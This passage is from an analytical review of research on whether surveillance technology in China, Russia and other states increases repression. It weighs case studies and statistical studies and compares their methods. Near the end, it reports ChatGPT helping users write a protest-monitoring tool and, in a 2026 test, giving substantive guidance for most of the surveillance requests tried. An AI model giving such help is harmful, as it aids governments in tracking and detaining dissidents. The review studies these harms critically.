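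A leaked list from Aksu prefecture connects the platform to detentions more directly. It names over 2,000 detainees whom the IJOP had apparently flagged and whom officials then evaluated and sent to "political education", according to Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020). Because the list covers only detainees, estimating how much a flag raised the risk of detention would also require data on people who were flagged but not detained, and on people who were detained without a flag.

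Officials could detain people without a flag from the surveillance system. The UN human rights office (OHCHR 2022) found that Chinese law on terrorism and "extremism" was so vague that it gave officials wide discretion. Police could send people to the centres for acts too minor to be crimes. None of the former detainees the office interviewed had a lawyer, and none felt able to challenge the decision. The authorities also gathered information in person, and since 2014 had sent 200,000 officials to visit and monitor families at home.

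The mass detentions therefore fail the but-for test, because the government could have carried them out using the visitors' reports. It had decided on a campaign whose documents said that people "who ought to be taken, should be taken". The South China Morning Post reported that Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch called predictive policing a "pseudoscientific fig leaf" for repression, which implies that the platform gave the state an excuse for detentions it already wanted.

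The claim that the technology led to an arrest can still be strong for a particular detainee. A visitor would probably not notice, for example, that a family used more electricity than usual. But suppose that officials in one county intend to detain 100 people and the platform gives them 150 names. Without it they would still find 100 people, but many would be different people, so the platform would have changed who was detained but not how many. If officials had no fixed number in mind and investigated every name they received, the platform could also have raised the total. The app doesn't show which of these happened.

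### Red health codes for bank depositors

In April 2022 four small banks in China's Henan province stopped customers from withdrawing their savings, and depositors began travelling to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to protest. In June their pandemic health codes turned red, which restricted where they could go, although red was meant for people with COVID-19 and their close contacts. Chang and Luo (2022), in *Protesters in China accuse city officials of abusing its COVID passport app*, reported that several people's codes had changed when they scanned in at Zhengzhou's main station.

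According to Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga*, the city's own investigation found that 1,317 depositors had received red codes, of whom 446 were already in Zhengzhou. The other 871 were elsewhere and got red codes when they scanned the city's code from home. Two officials on the city's pandemic staff, Feng Xianbin and Zhang Linlin, had decided to assign the red codes and ordered three others to do it.

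Officials supplied the names, and the software did not identify any opponents. The announcement did not explain how officials had obtained the banks' customer details. One depositor said that the codes of four relatives on the same household registration had also turned red, so officials may have blocked whole families. The health code was digital surveillance without AI, and it could work without arrests.

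This case has stronger evidence than any of the others that the system did the blocking, because the authorities admitted it and the codes changed back when the press reported it. The remaining question is whether Zhengzhou would have stopped the depositors by other means. It could have put more police at the station to stop those who arrived, but stopping 871 people elsewhere would have required police in each of their home towns, perhaps using the Golden Shield's ID alerts. The health code let a few officials do it from one office. The case is strong that the depositors' travel would not have been restricted without the health code, but weaker that the code affected protest, because Sixth Tone reported that hundreds of depositors still reached Zhengzhou over those months.

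Publicity interrupted this use of the codes. The family's codes turned green on 14 June, the day of heavy press coverage, and on 22 June the city announced that Feng Xianbin had lost his post and Zhang Linlin had been demoted. The Communist Party imposed these penalties, not a court. *Health Codes of Depositors at Henan's Rural Banks Mysteriously Turn Red Again* (Feng, 2022) reported that some depositors' codes were red again by 8 July.

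### Why known cases cannot give an average

These cases became known because people were able to record and publicize them. Moscow detainees could call OVD-Info's hotline, Glukhin had lawyers and could take his case to a court outside Russia, and the Henan depositors were numerous and attracted the national press. Detainees in countries without such a group, or who never learned why police stopped them, are missing from the record. Some of the most effective uses are probably missing too, since police have reason to hide a method that works.

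The public record also omits failures, because people do not report the day a camera overlooked them. On Russia Day 2022, police detained 43 people in the Moscow metro. The system caught nearly all the people on the list who entered the metro that day if there were 50 of them, but missed more than 99% if there were 5,000. The public record would be the same in both cases, and the Moscow transport department refused to give a court information about the people on its lists.

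Even a complete set of cases would not show how much the technology adds to repression. Suppose that police in a city make 500 political arrests in a year, 50 of them after a facial recognition alert. If police would have missed all 50 people without the software, it raised arrests from 450 to 500, or by 11%. If they would have found 40 of them at home within the week, it raised arrests from 490 to 500, or by 2%. A journalist would find the same 50 stories either way. The stories can establish that such arrests happen and how they happen. For example, an officer can stop a known critic on a platform two minutes after an alert.

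Documented cases of facial recognition could become rarer even if the police use it more, just as arrest totals can fall while repression grows. In *Repression in Russia in 2025* (2026), OVD-Info counted a third as many arrests at protests as in 2024, and fewer than in any other year of the war. The group does not think repression has eased, because the average sentence in political cases had risen from six years in 2021 to eight, and the state was concealing more information.

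## What the studies share and where they differ

The Moscow arrests show how an alert can lead to a detention, but only statistical studies can estimate how much surveillance adds to repression on average. The main studies cover different technologies in different places.

| Study | Technology | Years | Unit | Outcome | Design | Size of effect | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
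| Xu, first phase | Police databases, ID checks, internet monitoring | 1994–2007 | County and year | Spending on police, prosecutors and courts | Difference-in-differences; lagged-outcome model | +3.6% to +11.6% | Award-winning police bureaus would not have raised spending anyway, and the award itself did not raise it |
| Xu, camera pilots | Street cameras | 2006–2017 | County and year | Recorded political prisoners | Staggered difference-in-differences | +0.095 a year, on an average of 0.13 | Nothing else raised arrests faster in the pilots after 2012 |
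| Beraja and colleagues, prefectures | Facial recognition | Contracts 2013–2019, unrest 2014–2020 | Prefecture and quarter | Reported unrest | Weather combined with past purchases | Weather's effect a quarter smaller per standard deviation of contracts | Heavy buyers do not differ in other ways that weaken the weather's effect |
| *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption* | Facial recognition and cameras | Not yet published | City, and distance from cameras | Protests | Association | Fewer protests; size not yet published | Cities that bought the software did not also police protest differently |
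| Carter and Carter | Huawei projects, mostly telecoms | 2000–2017 | Country and year | Experts' score for arrests over online posts | Generalized synthetic control | +0.207 in autocracies; no clear effect in democracies | Governments did not buy ahead of a planned crackdown |
| Beraja and colleagues, trade | Chinese surveillance AI | 2005–2020 | Country | Quality of elections | Change over the whole period | −0.56 per standard deviation of imports during unrest, outside mature democracies | Imports cause the decline, which the study does not claim |
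| Frantz and colleagues | Digital repression, mainly censorship and shutdowns | 2001–2017 | Autocratic regime and year | Any protest of 50 people or more | Regression with controls | −4.8 percentage points per unit | Protest does not both prompt repression and fade by itself |

### Facial recognition and arrests

Two of these studies measure repression of individuals. Xu studies cameras and counts political prisoners. Carter and Carter study mainly telecommunications networks and use experts' ratings of how likely an arrest is. Both studies of facial recognition in China measure protest instead. None of the studies in the table measures the effect of AI surveillance on arrests, so the claim that it leads states to coerce more individuals rests on evidence about older technology and on individual cases.

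The findings may not form a single causal chain in which cameras raise arrests, facial recognition raises them further, and the extra arrests reduce protest. Each step could fail. Better identification could even lower the number of arrests, because police who can name an organiser may give a warning instead, as Moscow police did with people they stopped in the metro. Arrests may also not reduce protest. In communist Poland, more surveillance was associated with more group protest.

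Researchers could match Xu's prisoner records to the prefectures' contracts, but such a study could probably detect only a large effect. The records cover 4,531 detentions between 2006 and 2017, or about 0.28 per prefecture per quarter, compared with 2.4 events of unrest. The records and contracts also overlap only from 2013 to 2017, when police were still building up their stock of contracts.

### Cameras with more arrests but no less protest

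Xu found more political prisoners in the counties that piloted cameras. In the prefecture study, cameras without facial recognition did not detectably change the effect of weather on unrest, and the street-photograph study found no reliable link between a city's camera density and its protests. If all three results are right, cameras increased arrests without reducing protest.

The difference between the two outcomes could be real. The pilots added about 63 recorded prisoners a year across some 650 counties, and most of the prisoners in Xu's records had been detained for offences such as speech and association. Many Chinese protests are about unpaid wages or seized land, and jailing a few dozen activists would hardly affect those.

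Another reason is that the pilots added cameras to the databases and ID tracking that police already had, so the arrests in Xu's study may come from the combination. Similarly, the two studies of facial recognition find the strongest results where police have both cameras and software.

Other disagreements about cameras probably come from differences in measurement. An effect within 200 metres may not show up across a city. Zhaowen Guo linked cameras to fewer protests using spending data, which may also include spending on software and staff.

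The finding that cameras alone do not reduce protest across a city or prefecture is fairly robust, because it appears in both contract data and street photographs, which have different gaps. The finding on facial recognition lacks this support, because both studies identify buyers from procurement records and could share the same gaps.

### Effects that fade and effects that grow

In Xu's data, the gap between pilot and other counties had closed by 2017, and Chen and Zhan found that surveillance raised everyday compliance only temporarily. Carter and Carter, by contrast, found effects in autocracies that held steady or grew for ten years after a Huawei transfer.

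The comparison groups may explain this. Chinese counties outside the pilots could install cameras later, which would close the gap. Carter and Carter instead compare buyers with countries that have no recorded transfer, so the gap can stay open. The growth could also reflect which countries bought early, since only those countries have ten years of later data.

People may adapt differently to different tools. They can learn to avoid cameras or keep quiet on social media, but they cannot get around a national internet shutdown by being careful.

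### Why the effects cannot be averaged

Meta-analysis can't combine these studies into one figure because they estimate different quantities. Xu reports an effect in prisoners per county per year, and Carter and Carter report one in points on a scale of expert opinion. Beraja and colleagues estimate how much AI surveillance weakens the effect of weather on unrest.

Converting the estimates to standard deviations does not make them comparable, because a standard deviation depends on how much the sample varies. Both studies by Beraja and colleagues measure unrest by counting events in GDELT, a database of events in the news. The standard deviation is 18.5 events in the prefecture study and 16,894 between countries in the trade study. If a system prevented 10 events, the effect would be 0.54 standard deviations in the prefecture study and 0.0006 in the trade study.

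The number of prisoners in Xu's study rises by 73%, but percentage changes are not meaningful for expert scores, where zero is close to the average and does not mean an absence of repression. The studies also differ in the treatment they measure. Xu compares counties with and without pilots, Beraja and colleagues measure the effect of one standard deviation more contracts, and Carter and Carter look at countries that received at least $1 million of equipment. Even the signs of the effects are hard to compare, since more arrests and fewer protests can both mean tighter control.

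### Do null results go unpublished?

A meta-analysis would normally test whether null results are missing from the literature. If none are missing, the results of small studies should scatter evenly around those of large ones. A gap on one side suggests that researchers or journals have held back disappointing findings. This test also needs many estimates of the same quantity, which these studies don't provide, so the evidence here on missing results is only circumstantial.

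Beraja and colleagues report the null result for cameras alone in a footnote and an appendix, although it is important to their argument. The University of Chicago study that found only limited evidence that Chinese exports reduce unrest is a thesis. By contrast, Carter and Carter report in their main text that they found no clear effect in democracies, and *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption* reports its null result for cameras in the abstract. These last two null results each accompany a positive result and help explain it, and a study that found no effect at all might have been harder to publish.

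Selection of this kind would also exaggerate effects. The main prefecture estimate has a standard error of 0.115, so an estimate must reach about 0.23 to be significant at the 5% level. If the true reduction were 0.10 and journals accepted only significant results, every published estimate would be more than twice the true size. The published estimate is 0.227, almost exactly at the threshold. This does not show that selection took place, and the journal printed two versions that miss the 5% level, but a repeat of the study could well find a smaller effect. Xu's prisoner estimate is less vulnerable to this problem because it is 3.4 times its standard error.

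Case studies involve selection too. According to Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, Sania and colleagues chose their six AI systems partly because enough reliable information about them was accessible, including investigative reporting and leaks. A system that police bought but never got working is less likely to be the subject of reporting or leaks.

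### Shared records and shared errors

Agreement between studies is most convincing when they could not all be wrong for the same reason. If two studies each have a 20% chance of being misled, the chance that both are misled is 4% if their faults are independent and 20% if the same fault would mislead both.

Studies of Chinese surveillance rely heavily on procurement notices. Beraja and colleagues, Rothschild, Han Zhang's study of grid workers and the street-photograph study all use them. A city that publishes few contracts may also keep its protests out of the news. If it then became more open, its recorded purchases and recorded unrest would rise together, even if actual purchases and unrest had not changed. This would exaggerate how strongly police purchases respond to unrest and hide any reduction in unrest after those purchases.

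The cross-country studies rely on ratings by V-Dem's experts. Three of the four scores that Carter and Carter use as outcomes (filtering, shutdowns and social media monitoring) are also part of the index that Frantz and colleagues use to explain protest. This overlap makes it risky to combine the two studies and conclude that Huawei equipment increases digital repression, which then reduces protest. If experts wrongly rated a country as repressive because it had few protests, the error could affect both steps. Carter and Carter tested directly whether Huawei transfers affect protest and found no clear effect.

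The studies also share news databases as a source. Beraja and colleagues start their prefecture data on unrest in 2014 because GDELT greatly expanded its sources that year, and they consider its earlier coverage less complete and reliable. Their trade study, however, uses data on deals and unrest from before 2014. Because more sources mean more recorded events, a country's "high unrest" years will tend to be later ones. More than half of the recorded AI deals also date from 2018 or later, so in the election analysis, the estimate for imports during high unrest may partly reflect recent imports in general. This is a smaller worry because the estimate stays about as large when Beraja and colleagues control for a country's total AI imports.

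### Autocracies, democracies and the countries in between

Carter and Carter find that Huawei's effects on filtering and shutdowns are clearly larger in autocracies than in democracies. The trade study shows a similar difference for elections. In autocracies and weak democracies, buying more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest is associated with a 0.56-point fall in the election index, while in mature democracies it is associated with a 0.09-point rise. The groups contain different countries, so the estimates are roughly independent, and the gap between them is about three times its standard error. In the four versions with more controls, the gap is between 1.6 and 2.7 times its standard error.

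The two studies use different cutoffs for democracy, so a weak democracy can count as democratic in Carter and Carter but non-democratic in the trade study.

These countries in the middle may account for much of the results. In Carter and Carter's data, social media monitoring rose most in whichever group contained the countries near the dividing line. In the trade study, a country that holds no elections automatically gets the lowest election score, so the decline in scores must come from governments that still held elections that mattered enough to manipulate.

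Both results fit the view of Carrozza and colleagues that imported surveillance helps aspiring autocrats more than established ones, although aspiring autocrats might well have tightened control anyway. Beraja and colleagues find that elections worsen in the two years after such imports, which is some evidence that the imports often come first. But a government could have planned both, so the pattern may be real even if the equipment did not cause it.

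### How far the Chinese results carry over

China has identity records for its residents, money for cameras, and police and neighbourhood workers who can visit people at home. Xu argues that modern dictatorships seldom use large-scale human surveillance because it is expensive and damages trust. Research on grid workers suggests that China combines human and digital surveillance. If so, the effects Xu attributes to the Golden Shield may depend on a network of people that many importing countries lack.

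Capacity is uneven even within China. Zhang, Xu and Liu of the University of Macau (not the Zhang and Xu discussed above) did fieldwork at a county office in eastern China that controls online content. They describe the office as a "toothless tiger", short of technology, power and labour. It coped by outsourcing surveillance, organising mass reporting and borrowing staff.

Whether surveillance software achieves more in a weak state than in a strong one depends on what the weak state's police lack. Suppose that software raises the number of protest organisers police find in a strong state from 80 to 90 out of 100, and that police in a weak state find 20 without it. If the weak state's police mainly lack the organisers' names, software might raise their total to 60, a gain of 40. If they lack officers and vehicles, the total might reach only 25. We cannot tell from the strong state's gain of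 10 which is more likely.

Carter and Carter cite research showing that several governments imported tools of digital repression and then struggled to use them. They suggest this may be why Huawei also offers staff. In 2018, Ugandan police put spyware on the phone of Bobi Wine, a musician who had become a leading opponent of the president. Huawei engineers who shared an office with the police helped them intercept encrypted messages and track Wine's location. Engineers gave similar help against journalists in Zambia.

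Foreign staff can therefore make up for some missing skills, but the Ugandan police already knew whom they wanted to watch. Identifying a stranger in a crowd also requires a good register of faces, and detaining many strangers requires many officers. Carter and Carter note that shutdowns may be easier to carry out than surveillance, which may partly explain why Huawei's estimated effect on shutdowns in autocracies is twice its effect on arrests.

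Other governments may also use the information for different purposes. In Xu's theory, better information leads rulers to replace general benefits with arrests. The Chinese company ZTE helped Venezuela create a "fatherland card" that records party membership, voting behaviour, social media use and medical history. According to Carter and Carter, the government appears to use it both to monitor dissidents and to divert state resources to loyalists. Arrest counts would not capture the second use.

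### Language models that read messages

Almost all of this evidence predates language models that could interpret messages on a large scale. The data on prisoners and Huawei projects end in 2017, those on prefecture contracts in 2019, and those on trade deals in 2021.

The Golden Shield searched the internet for keywords. A language model can also recognise an invitation to a protest that uses none of them, such as a suggestion to "go for a walk" in the main square on Saturday. It could save a great deal of labour too. An average Chinese county has about 500,000 residents. If each sent two messages a day and an officer could read 2,000 a day, reading everything would take 500 officers. If a model passed on one message in 1,000, one officer could read them in half a day. Many of those messages would still be innocent, but an understaffed office like the one Zhang and colleagues studied could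 gain a lot.

There is evidence that people doing surveillance work have tried to use these models. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) describes a case from February 2025, when OpenAI banned accounts it linked to China. Their users had asked ChatGPT to debug code for a tool that would search social media for human rights demonstrations and send the results to Chinese authorities. The model helped to write the software, but that is not evidence that a model read the posts or that police arrested anyone.

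Hussain also tested how ChatGPT's public website responded to surveillance requests between March and May 2026. The requests ranged from planning camera networks to profiling individuals. ChatGPT gave substantive guidance at the first attempt for 33 of 55 requests in plain language. This does not estimate how often it helps in general, because Hussain wrote the requests to explore what the chatbot would produce. Some of the tasks also have ordinary uses. The study measures the help available to a user, not its effect on repression.

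Researchers will find it harder to observe this kind of surveillance than cameras. Police can use a public chatbot, or run a downloadable model on their own computers, without signing a contract that appears in procurement records. Street photographs would not reveal it either, and V-Dem's experts would have to guess how many messages the police were reading.

Prisoner records might provide better evidence. If language models help police find critics through their messages, the share of political prisoners held for online activity should rise. That share was about 10.6% in Xu's data, which cover 2006 to 2017. But the share would probably rise anyway as more of life moves online, so researchers would have to compare places where police have adopted the models with places where they haven't.
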